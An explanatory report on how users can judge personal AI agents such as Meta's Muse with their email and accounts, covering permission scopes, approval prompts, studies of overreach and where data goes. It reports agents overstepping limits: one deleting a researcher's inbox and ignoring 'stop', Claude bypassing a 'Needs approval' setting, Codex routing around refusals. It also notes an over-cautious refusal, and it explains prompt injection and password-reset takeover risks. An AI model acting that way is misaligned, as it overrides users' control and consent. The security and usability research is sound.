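# Can Users Judge Whether to Trust an AI Agent with Their Data, Email and Accounts?

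## What an agent with access to your accounts is, and what judging it requires

A personal AI agent is a program that does tasks for someone online, such as reading their mail, filling in forms, making bookings and in some cases paying. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the steps, and the software around it, called the scaffold, carries them out. Because an agent can act, unlike a plain chatbot, it may cancel the wrong contract when it misreads an email, rather than just give a wrong answer.

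The rest of this report returns repeatedly to one example, in which a user connects their inbox to an agent and asks it to cancel the subscriptions they no longer use. People already do something close to this. Chris Franco, who founded a marketing firm in New York, says in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he let his agents search his Gmail and sort the receipts into a spreadsheet so that he could manage and cancel subscriptions. He said that within ten minutes they had found a few he wasn't using.

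### How the agent works

The model itself can only take in text (and usually images) and produce more text. To let it run errands, the scaffold gives it the user's request and a list of tools, such as a mail search and a web browser. The model then writes a call to one of the tools, such as an inbox search for "your receipt" or "renews on". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model writes its next call based on them, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user.

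The scaffold also includes a memory and a store of credentials. A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the scaffold saves notes and files and gives the model the relevant ones later. The credentials are the passwords, access tokens and login cookies that let the agent into accounts.

Judging the model is therefore only part of judging the agent. Two products that share a model can have very different powers over a mailbox if their scaffolds differ. If the model and scaffold both run on the company's servers, the company can change either one overnight without the user installing anything.

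In the subscription errand, the inbox shows who charges the user every month. It mostly doesn't show whether the user still watches, reads or attends what they pay for, so the agent has to ask or guess. Cancelling usually happens on each company's own website, so the agent also needs more than access to the inbox.

### What is on sale

Until recently most people who used agents did so for technical work, but Meta's Muse changed that. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, according to Playtech's *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală*, and within weeks people had downloaded it more than 3.4 million times. ("Muse" here always means the agent, not Meta's language model Muse Spark.) Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal used Muse for a week and wrote about it in an article that Mint republished. Each user gets a virtual machine, in effect a rented computer in Meta's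 data centres with its own files and web browser. The app is free up to a usage limit, with paid plans from $20 a month.

OpenAI presented its own personal agents, Dots, on 29 September, and Playtech reports that they also work on a virtual computer in the cloud. CBS News already treats Dots as commercially available and names Instinct as another choice. Nguyen writes that Instinct is popular mainly with power users in Silicon Valley. She says ChatGPT and Claude can do much the same things, but their features are more complicated and require a premium subscription. Google's Gemini can also work with a user's Gmail and calendar once they connect them, and Google is unusual in running both the agent and the mailbox.

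### Three ways into an account

The cleanest way to give an agent access to an account is to grant it a scope, which is a defined set of powers over that account. The user clicks "connect" and signs in on the mail provider's own page, and the provider issues the agent a token that works only for those powers. The agent never receives the password, and the user can withdraw the token later. Nguyen gave Muse "read only" access to her Gmail in this way, so it could see her messages but couldn't delete or send any. The mail provider's servers enforce this limit. If the agent tries to send a message with a read-only token, they refuse, regardless of what the model has written.

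Most websites offer no such token to a consumer's agent. A gym or newspaper has only a login page, so the agent uses a browser session in which the user has already logged in. When Nguyen wanted Muse to book childcare, she signed in to the booking site herself inside the agent's browser, and the agent then made the reservations while she cooked lunch. The site receives a valid login cookie and can't readily distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, so the agent can usually do nearly everything the user could do there, including changing the address or buying an upgrade, except where the site requires the password again.

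The third way is to hand over the password itself. Muse has what Meta calls a "secure credentials store", and Meta says the agent can use the passwords in it without seeing them. If that's true, nobody can trick the model into revealing a password. But the agent can still log in with it, and can do so again when a session expires.

Products mix these three ways of giving access. For the subscription errand, a user might grant the agent read access to the inbox, log in by hand to a streaming service and store the password for a newspaper, without fully realizing that these are three different kinds of decision.

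### Why the inbox matters most

An email account holds years of private correspondence, and access to it can also give access to other accounts. When someone requests a password reset, the site emails them a link, and anyone who can open that link can choose a new password. Many services also email a one-time code when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device.

So "read only" access restricts an agent less than it sounds. An agent that can read the inbox and use its own browser can reset a password by requesting a reset link on the website and opening it from the email. Nothing suggests that agents on sale do this unprompted. The danger is that someone else gains control of the agent, either by breaking into it or through prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Accounts that require a code from an authenticator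 app, or a passkey (a login key that stays on the user's device), are safer because access to the inbox isn't enough to open them.

Trevor Hilligoss, chief intelligence officer at the security firm SpyCloud, told Nguyen that people ordinarily keep their email, shopping and bank accounts behind separate logins, and that connecting them all to one service exposes them all to a single break-in. Users reach Muse through their Facebook account, so whoever hacks that account gets everything they have shared with the agent. Meta doesn't generally require a second login step such as a code.

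### What people say they would hand over

Several companies surveyed consumers about agents in 2026. Thales' *Digital Trust Index* (2026) is the most useful here because it covers specific tasks and Thales published the question and sample. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 14,300 adults in 13 countries in January and February. In one question, respondents were asked to pick from a list the online chores they would gladly leave to an "AI helper", or answer "none".

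Security Affairs' *The AI Trust Paradox* reports that 34% of survey respondents would let an AI helper cancel unused subscriptions, the most popular task. 32% would let it switch them to cheaper deals, and 25% would let it buy an item once the price dropped to a set level. The least popular tasks were reading and replying to their emails, at 13%, and moving money between their bank accounts, at 7%. A third of respondents chose none of the tasks.

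The top answer was the subscription errand, which about a third of respondents would hand over, while barely an eighth would let an agent into their email. But an agent that doesn't read email or bank statements has no obvious way to find the subscriptions. Some of the gap may be because the email option also included replying, which is a bigger step than reading. Still, the most likely explanation is that people respond to the errand as described and don't work out what access it requires.

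In the press release for its index, Thales (2026) reports that 23% of consumers trust companies to use AI responsibly with their data. But the question printed in the full report is how a respondent's trust in a company would *change* on learning that it uses generative AI, and 77% said they would not trust it more. The 23% in the release looks very much like the remainder. If so, it counts only people whose trust would increase and leaves out anyone who already trusted the company and wouldn't change their mind. Separately, 77% said they were worried about AI "helpers" acting for them.

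Ping Identity's 2026 survey gives a much bleaker picture, at least in the summary by Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents*. Only 5% of consumers are comfortable with AI acting with their approval, and 3% with routine transactions without it. Yet in the same survey only 22% would rule out every financial transaction, and 42% would let an agent spend up to $100 at most. These are hard to reconcile until one adds up the comfort figures. With the 56% who accept AI for low-stakes support and the 29% who accept recommendations, they come to 93%, which suggests that each respondent picked a single option from a ladder. The 5% would then be those who chose that exact rung. This is a guess, since Biometric Update gives neither the wording nor the sample size. (For the previous year's survey, Ping Identity's *With only 23% confident in spotting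 scams, consumers crave stronger security* (2025) reports 10,500 respondents in eleven countries.)

Ping's results for India show how much the wording matters. In CIOL's *Can Enterprises Trust AI Agents With Autonomous Access?*, an interview with one of Ping's executives, 73% of respondents in India would give an agent read access to their email to save five hours a week. That is more than five times Thales' 13% for email. The countries and tasks differ, but Ping's question also names a reward. The identity company Okta found a similar swing when it offered respondents control. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports that 37% of North American consumers are ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them or take on routine tasks, and that for most uses the share passes 50% once they can approve or undo the action.

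All three companies sell products for managing logins and permissions. Partway through its report, Thales describes its own identity software. Help Net Security's *Ping Identity introduces enterprise security for personal AI agents* (2026) describes a system Ping sells for controlling the personal agents that employees bring to work. A finding that the public is nervous and wants visible controls helps the companies sell these products. The numbers may still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to look at the questions before the headlines.

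The larger limitation is that these surveys measure willingness. They can't distinguish someone who hands over their inbox after checking the agent carefully from someone who does so without thinking about it. A survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON, which polled 2,026 American adults in October 2026, comes closer to measuring judgement. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% use an agent at least weekly for a personal task, while 43% lack confidence that they could judge whether an agent's request is legitimate. (The 68% is so high that many respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots.) Among Baby Boomers, 61% had little or no such confidence, compared with 28% of Millennials. The survey didn't test whether respondents could tell a real request from a fraudulent one, so Millennials may be better at this or just more confident.

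### Trust that fits the agent

Trust is the user's attitude toward an agent, while trustworthiness depends on how the agent actually behaves. Two people can therefore differ in how much they trust the same agent. Franco lets Muse search his mail, but the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that he wouldn't trust any commercially available agent with his. They can disagree without either being mistaken about Muse, because Franco mainly argues that the benefits outweigh the risk, and a person can accept a risk for that reason without having measured it.

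*Trust in Automation* (2004), by the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard account of how trust should relate to trustworthiness. The paper is about machinery such as autopilots and factory controls. It defines trust as the attitude that an automated system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on the system where it fails, and too little leads them to leave a good tool unused, so more trust is not in itself an improvement.

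Lee and See add two measures of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user who feels about equally comfortable with an agent that errs once in ten errands and one that errs once in ten thousand has low-resolution trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system, or to a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. A user with specific trust might rely on an agent to find receipts, refuse to let it decide what counts as unused, and reconsider both choices after an update.

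Nguyen's week with Muse shows why specificity matters for consumer agents, since no single level of trust in Muse fits all of its results. The agent found a forgotten dentist bill in her inbox and filled in a long form correctly from her emails. When she asked about a referral offer at her gym, it returned a promotion from a different gym on the opposite coast. It also told a colleague of hers that the colleague's car insurance was already as cheap as it could get. Nothing in that answer showed that it was wrong, and the colleague found out only because one of the insurers phoned her with an offer that saved $420 a year.

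That suggests a test for whether a user is judging an agent at all. A judgement is meaningful if it would have come out differently had the agent been unsafe. Probability theory makes the idea exact:

odds of "unsafe" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | unsafe) ÷ P(evidence | safe)

Say a user puts the odds that an agent will mishandle their mail at 1 to 4. They open the app and find a friendly mascot and a clean design. Careless companies can afford designers too, so this evidence is about as probable either way, the ratio is close to 1, and the odds should stay at 1 to 4 however reassured the user feels. Now suppose they learn of a safeguard that 80% of safe agents have and only 20% of unsafe ones. The ratio is a quarter, and the odds drop to 1 to 16. (The percentages are invented. For real products hardly anyone knows them, which is a good part of the difficulty.)

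"Safe" also covers several things, and evidence about one may be worthless for another, so it helps to split the judgement into four questions.

Judging an agent requires knowing what it can reach. In the subscription errand, it can reach the inbox, every site where the user has logged in on its behalf, every password in its store, and anything else these give it access to.

Judging an agent requires knowing where the data goes, because even a perfectly competent agent could send private mail somewhere the user would never have agreed to. The user's mail leaves the provider and passes through a computer that the agent's company runs. Meta says it won't use what people share with Muse to target advertising, but can use it to train AI models unless they opt out.

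Judging the agent requires knowing how it behaves when the task turns tricky. One of the subscriptions might be a family plan that the user pays for and a parent watches every night, with receipts that look just like those for a plan nobody uses. Or one of the emails in the inbox might contain instructions that a stranger wrote for the agent to find.

Judging an agent also requires knowing what happens after a failure. A streaming plan is easy to restart, but a discounted rate that the company no longer offers to new customers may be gone for good. It matters whether the user finds out, whether they can cut off the agent's access, and who bears the loss.

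The answer to one of these questions can make another less pressing. If the agent can only read mail and draw up a list, roughly as Franco used his, a wrong guess about the family plan wastes a few seconds of the user's time. If it can also log in and cancel, the same guess leaves the parent without their evening television, so the user needs to know far more about how the agent behaves.

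## What permission screens and approval prompts tell the user

Users have two official sources of information about what an agent can reach. The permission screen appears once, when the user connects an account, and lists the scopes the agent will hold. Approval prompts appear while the agent works, and each one lets the user allow or refuse a single action.

### Granting an agent access to Gmail

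Suppose the user with the unwanted subscriptions clicks "connect Gmail" in an agent's settings. The agent's company has already decided which of Gmail's scopes to request, so the user doesn't pick from the full list. After the user signs in, Google's page shows the agent's name and a line for each scope. For the read-only scope, the user sees something like a statement that the app can view their email messages and settings. If the user agrees, the agent can fetch mail at any time from then on, even when the user is away.

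Gmail's permission scopes differ mainly by type of action. One lets a program send mail but not read it. Another lets it read, write and send mail but not permanently delete it, and the broadest adds permanent deletion. A metadata scope shows senders, subject lines and labels but not the text of messages. No scope limits a program to certain senders, dates or topics. A read-only token gives access to every message in the account, including attachments, so a user can't give an agent access to only last year's receipts.

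The metadata scope might be enough for the first half of the errand. The agent could identify most of the companies that charge the user from senders and subject lines such as "Your receipt from", although prices and renewal dates are usually in the message body. The agent's company would have to choose to build its product that way, and the agent couldn't use Gmail's search, which doesn't work under this scope.

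The permission screen for read-only Gmail access does not warn users that this access includes emailed login codes. The scope covers a login code from a bank like any other message. The metadata scope, which excludes message bodies, only partly helps because some services put the code in the subject line.

The screen also can't show what the agent will do with the access it is given. A user can learn that the agent could read their medical correspondence, but not whether it will. An agent looking for subscriptions might open forty receipts or four thousand private letters, depending on which searches the model writes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why a list of permissions shown in advance suits agents less well than ordinary apps. Such a list relies on the developer knowing beforehand what the program will need, whereas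 an agent works that out during the task, partly from what its tools return.

Some researchers have built systems that let users grant narrower permissions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes one in which the user can type a request, such as access to the calendar for July. A model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before it takes effect. When the agent runs into a limit, a dashboard shows what further access it would need. The user has to notice when two permissions overlap, because removing one may leave the access in place under the other.

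### From the user's wish to an enforced limit

A well-chosen setting protects the user only if the software acts on it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set limits on an agent, nearly all of them research proposals. Its taxonomy divides the handling of a limit, such as a requirement that the agent ask before sending anything, into specification, derivation and enforcement.

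Specification is how the user tells the system what an agent may do. Some systems offer a fixed menu, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept free text or structured rules, one accepts the user's own program code, and five accept no specification from the user. A menu is quick to use, but it has no option for a rule such as "ask me, except when you're writing to my sister".

Derivation is how the software turns the user's statement into the rule it stores. The software can keep the user's choice unchanged, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or have a model guess the rule from the user's request. Errors in a limit can go unnoticed at this step. If the model applies a limit on "send" only to email, the agent might send calendar invitations to a dozen people without asking.

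Enforcement happens when the agent tries to act. Ordinary program code can compare the action with the rule, which is called deterministic enforcement because it gives the same answer every time. A second model, called an automatic reviewer, can judge whether the action complies and approve or block it. The software can also stop and ask the user. Or there may be no check, and the user must rely entirely on the agent to follow its instructions.

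*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with an incident that shows the risk of relying on instructions. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop.

Users of commercial products normally see only the first step. A switch marked "ask first" looks the same whether program code, a second model or nothing enforces it.

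Of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner examined, twelve require little effort from the user, eleven express their rules in a formal language precise enough to analyse, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. None does all three, though five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Nearly all the systems guard against a benign agent that makes mistakes or is manipulated by prompt injection, but only one treats the agent's own provider as a possible adversary, so this research offers little to users who mainly worry about the company running the agent.

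The two researchers then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude and ChatGPT as ordinary chatbots with account connections, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two agents that work on files on the user's computer, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers set up new accounts, connected either a local folder or a Gmail account made for the tests, and asked for ordinary tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access and tried again. Hardly any of this takes special skill, so a cautious user could do much the same with a spare mailbox.

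In Claude, the user can set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". When Michael and Roesner set drafts to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July. They conclude that a model sometimes decides whether approval is needed without the user being told, and that the user can prevent this only by removing the model's access to the tool.

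The harm here is slight, because a draft isn't sent to anyone and the researchers had asked for one. But it makes the setting less reliable for the user. "Needs approval" turned out to mean something like "needs approval unless a model infers that you have already given it", and the user cannot find out how broadly that exception applies.

Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw permission inside Claude Cowork once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the history and still had it when reopened, contrary to the app's warning. To end access permanently, they had to use the operating system's controls, if it had any, or uninstall the app.

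ChatGPT behaved differently in its two modes. As a chatbot, it required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where the model operates a browser on a remote computer, the researchers found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT freely took actions that would otherwise have needed approval, including opening Gmail. This fits the fact that a logged-in browser session, unlike a token, has no scopes. A user accustomed to prompts in one mode could easily take their absence in the other as a sign that nothing important is happening.

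Codex disclosed its automatic reviewer most clearly. The reviewer has its own setting and is off by default. But the setting covers every tool in the session, so users can't let the reviewer decide on file reads while deciding on deletions themselves.

These results date from before Muse and Dots went on sale, and they may no longer hold even for the five products. Michael and Roesner reported Claude's behaviour to Anthropic on 2 July 2026, but they don't say in their paper whether Anthropic replied or changed anything. They warn that commercial agents change quickly and may not behave the same way twice when a model handles the permissions. Anyone who relies on "Needs approval" could ask for a draft, ideally more than once, and see whether a prompt appears.

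Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar problems in a wider survey of 18 commercial web agents, presented in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, permissions were too coarse, and options for revoking them were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found that the authorisation that takes effect in the system is broader than what users authorise on the screen, which is similar to what happened with Claude's drafts. The gap is therefore probably not limited to Anthropic and OpenAI.

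### Approval fatigue

Even a prompt that works as described helps only if the user reads it. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when prompts keep coming, predates AI agents. Android phones used to show an app's permissions at installation, and Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied how people dealt with those screens in 2012. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Android research as finding that users gave the screens limited attention and understood them poorly. Phones have since largely moved to asking when an app wants something, such as the user's location. Wu and colleagues say this suits phones because an app uses only a handful of protected resources. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for one request, so asking for each one interrupts the user repeatedly.

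Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's own count, which Salerno and colleagues cite. Attentive users would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were sensible, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Judging that would require knowing how they respond to requests they should refuse.

Yan measured this in an experiment with people closer to ordinary consumers, 113 American adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 belonged to the task. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach, and included reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

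A group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that overreached. The prompts therefore helped, but they were a weak safeguard. Fatigue can't fully explain why participants approved so much overreach, because the session took only about eleven minutes, including questionnaires. Many participants probably approved these actions because the actions sounded helpful.

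One of the seven actions, phoning the airport to confirm the flight, was arguably helpful. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed it, and many real users would welcome it. Without the phone call, participants approved 32% of the overreaching actions. Those approvals include 12 participants who let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet and 12 who let it read private messages. No real mail or money was at stake, which may have made participants less careful than usual.

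The best evidence here on how habits form over months concerns professionals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of a fast assistant, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

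The participants volunteered through professional contacts and online forums, and most of those interviewed use agents daily, so they differ from ordinary consumers. The survey also relies on their own reports of their habits. They see far more prompts than someone who uses an agent occasionally, which gives them more reason to tire of them. But they are also better placed to understand a technical request, and some work in isolated environments or keep backups that make mistakes recoverable. The habit of clicking through familiar prompts very likely carries over to consumers, though the percentages may differ.

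Nearly all respondents (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access. This rule of thumb makes sense for a folder of program code, because the agent can't alter the files. Read-only access to an inbox is much less reassuring, because the agent can still read sensitive messages such as login codes. Respondents seem aware of the difference, since 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

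When a user denies a request, it can also be unclear whether they object to that one action or to something broader. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. In the subscription errand, a user might refuse to let the agent submit a gym's cancellation form because they have decided to keep the membership. If the agent assumes they object only to the form, it may try to cancel by writing to the gym instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest that vendors let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach.

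### Handing the decision to a reviewer or a rule

Sending users fewer prompts could help if people can't attend to every one. Yan compared approval of every action with two ways of reducing prompts. In one, an automatic reviewer handled some actions and passed the rest to the user. In the other, participants set rules in advance by marking each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) as "allow", "ask" or "never".

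| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic reviewer, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

The automatic reviewer was a model that had assessed each of the 18 actions before the study, given the task and a neutral description of the action. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach referred to them. So even a reviewer that catches every case of overreach gives limited protection if it leaves the decision to a user who tends to approve requests.

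Eighteen scripted actions are an easy test, and real automated reviewers do miss things. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems failed to escalate some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Michael and Roesner add that model-based guards are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Reviewers can also be too cautious. In Michael and Roesner's tests, ChatGPT refused to send an email that they had requested but had worded like a prompt injection.

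The standing rules did worst, which surprised Yan. The 35 participants in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most of the decisions therefore came back to the participants as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

Part of that high rate is a selection effect. Participants firmly opposed to an agent reading private messages would have chosen "never" and not seen the prompt, so those who answered it were more permissive. But selection can't explain the overall result, which counts every action however it was decided. In total, 148 of the 245 overreach actions (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel that they've dealt with the matter and treat later prompts as a formality, but the experiment didn't test this.

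The results call for some caution because Yan assigned participants to groups at random at first, but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Also, only the difference between standing rules and approving everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of protection.

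A standing rule also works only if the system can tell which actions it covers. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort 120 tools into consequence categories from their names and descriptions. When a category was set to "never", relying on the model's sorting failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of those that didn't. A user who sets "never delete" would have no reason to suspect that the rule had missed a particular tool.

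### Predicting what the user would decide

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce prompts another way, by learning a user's preferences and answering for them. They first asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this time only. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the tool didn't need for the task.

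No participant made appropriate choices for all of the data, and fewer than a fifth did so for at least 90% of it. Sharing too much was the more common error, and 97% of participants made it at least once. They also withheld data that tasks required, including Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Better explanations on the permission screen might reduce sharing based on mistaken beliefs, but they would do less to stop people sharing data they already know is unnecessary.

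The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions. It uses a participant's earlier answers and background, together with the choices of similar participants. Its predictions matched 85.1% of the answers. Over 40 decisions, which a busy agent might need within a few days, the expected number of errors is

40 × (1 − 0.851) ≈ 6.

If the errors fell in the same proportions as in the study, about two of the six errors would share something the user wanted to keep private, and about four would block something the user was happy to share. The chance of getting through all 40 without an error would be 0.851⁴⁰, or roughly one in 600. This assumes that every user's decisions are equally predictable, which they aren't. The model got every answer right for about one participant in eight, but only 49% right for one whose preferences varied a lot.

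The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. Out of 40 decisions, the model would make about ten and leave the other thirty to the user. The chance of at least one error among those ten would be somewhat less than half.

A program that said yes to everything would have been right 69% of the time, compared with the model's 85.1%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers used for scoring were "always share". Without any history of the user's decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that program, although it would at least refuse some of the requests that the user wanted refused. A history of one to four queries raised its score to 77.7%. Wu and colleagues scored the model only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out permissions given or refused for one time only. These one-time answers made up more than half of participants'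 answers on average, and were presumably the cases where people were least sure.

The score counts a prediction as correct when it matches the user's choice, even if that choice was unwise. People tend to share too much, so an assistant that imitates them faithfully will also share too much. Salerno and colleagues make a related point about approvals given during real work. A user may click "allow" many times in a row because of fatigue or a deadline, and a system that learns from those clicks could turn them into a permanent policy.

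In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and compared them in three scenarios. User input considerably improved privacy and security, and help from a model reduced the mental effort of deciding. No design performed best in every context. Yan also mentions that when an assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, the rule could fit the original case but not a later one.

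The tests used three kinds of simulated user, so Janus can show how a design performs under fatigue that the researchers programmed in, but not how quickly real people tire. Roesner also co-wrote Janus, the survey of 21 systems and the study by Wu and colleagues, so the three are not independent of each other. All three are listed on the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* page.

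Brigham and colleagues give an example of why none of these designs can leave the user out entirely. An email asks the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and the agent may find nothing in the mailbox that shows which. The user would know at once if they read the prompt.

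## What a user can find out about where the data goes

A permission limits which messages an agent can fetch, but not what happens to its copies of them. For example, one email from the subscription errand is a notice that a streaming service's family plan renews next week. It includes the price, the last digits of the user's card and the name of the parent who uses the plan.

### One email's route through Muse

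The notice starts in the mailbox, where the mail provider stores it whether or not the user has an agent. Google's account settings list the programs that can access Gmail, and the user can remove any of them there. The list doesn't show which messages each program has fetched.

Once the user connects Gmail, Muse can copy the notice to the user's virtual machine in Meta's data centre, possibly before the user mentions subscriptions. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026), a connected Muse looks through email for anything important but doesn't download the whole inbox unless asked. Meta's policies forbid employees to look inside a user's virtual machine, but Meta vice president David Singleton acknowledged that employees technically could, in an interview described in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

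The notice then leaves the virtual machine. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's technical account of the system at launch, explains that the machine holds the main copy of the user's data but sends "limited data" out for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (reports on how the product is working). To judge a renewal notice, the model needs its text, so the text has to go to the servers that run the model. It may go several times in one errand, because each new call to the model includes earlier results. A separate set of models inspects what enters and leaves the main one, partly to catch prompt injection.

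Meta runs both the agent and the model. A smaller company often rents its model from another firm, so the notice would go to a second company, and the user would have two privacy policies to read.

Muse may also save a note to its memory, perhaps that the user pays for a family plan and a parent uses it. Deleting the email from Gmail wouldn't necessarily delete that note, but the user can read and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or reset its memory entirely. They can also read a record of what Muse has done, but not the logs on Meta's other servers.

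The data goes last to the streaming service's website, where Muse fills in the cancellation form. The service already knows about the plan, but it may learn why the user is leaving if the form asks. Other errands involve other companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), also from November, names Trainline, easyJet and Sainsbury's among its partners, and Stripe and Shopify as ways to pay. Each company keeps what it receives under its own terms, and resetting Muse doesn't delete those copies.

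### What Meta promises about training, advertising and deletion

Users can opt out of AI training in Muse's Settings, under "Data controls". Meta says in its November terms for the UK that, before training on the data of users who don't opt out, it removes details such as names and phone numbers, and that it doesn't use interactions containing private messages such as emails. If that's true, the renewal notice should never become training data.

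It is less clear what happens to the conversation about the notice. Suppose Muse summarises the notice and the user replies, "Keep that one, my mother watches it every night." Meta doesn't explain in the announcement whether that reply belongs to an interaction "containing" a private message. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's September announcement for the United States, mentions the opt-out but not the exception for email. Users who don't want to depend on the exception can turn the setting off.

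Meta promises to keep both Muse conversations and the data on the virtual machine out of its advertising systems. Facebook's policy, however, changed to allow the use of AI interactions to personalise ads, as Open Terms Archive records in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A user who discusses their streaming plans with an AI feature on Facebook can't rely on the promise Meta makes for Muse. The two policies are easy to confuse because Meta automatically connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads to Muse when the user keeps those accounts in the same Accounts Centre.

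Meta says that a reset deletes all of a user's Muse data. It gives no retention period in any of the three announcements, and doesn't explain whether a reset also deletes telemetry or copies already used for training. Its terms for other products suggest that users shouldn't expect a fixed date. Meta decides case by case how long it needs to keep some data from its separate Meta AI app. The policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026) noted in July, before Muse launched, that Meta's privacy policy gave no retention period for AI interactions.

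Products also differ in what they need to store. According to Anthropic, when Claude runs code on claude.ai, it works in a container whose files last only one session. A Muse machine persists so that the agent can keep working on an errand for weeks. Claude's design leaves fewer files behind, but it doesn't determine how long Anthropic keeps the conversation.

Meta doesn't say in these announcements whether employees or contractors ever read samples of Muse conversations, though the omission isn't evidence that they do. Anyone comparing Muse with Dots, Gemini or Claude would need to check each company's policy on human review separately, because opting out of training doesn't necessarily prevent it.

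### How Meta isolates Muse

Sheasha describes each virtual machine as two separate security zones. The agent, its files and its tools are in a restricted "cell", and the services that protect the user run outside it. A program that gains full control of the cell doesn't automatically control the rest of the machine. Meta designed it this way because it assumes that someone may attack the agent through the emails and web pages it reads.

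One of these services runs the credentials store. Meta says the store lets Muse use a password without seeing it. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* explains that the model works with placeholders, and the software replaces them with the real passwords and tokens only as a request leaves the machine. The text of an email can't be protected this way, because the model has to read it.

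Another service, Sentinel, checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel allows the request, blocks it or asks the user. SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the request and asks the user if it finds none. Meta calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of the decisions, although the policy check sounds deterministic.

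Meta also says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. This would prevent access to the inbox from giving access to the user's other accounts. The protection is more secure if program code removes those messages before the model sees them than if the model is merely instructed to ignore them, but Meta doesn't specify which method it uses. A user could request a reset link for an unimportant account and ask Muse to find it. A refusal would be mildly reassuring, but wouldn't show what Muse does when an attacker is trying to manipulate it.

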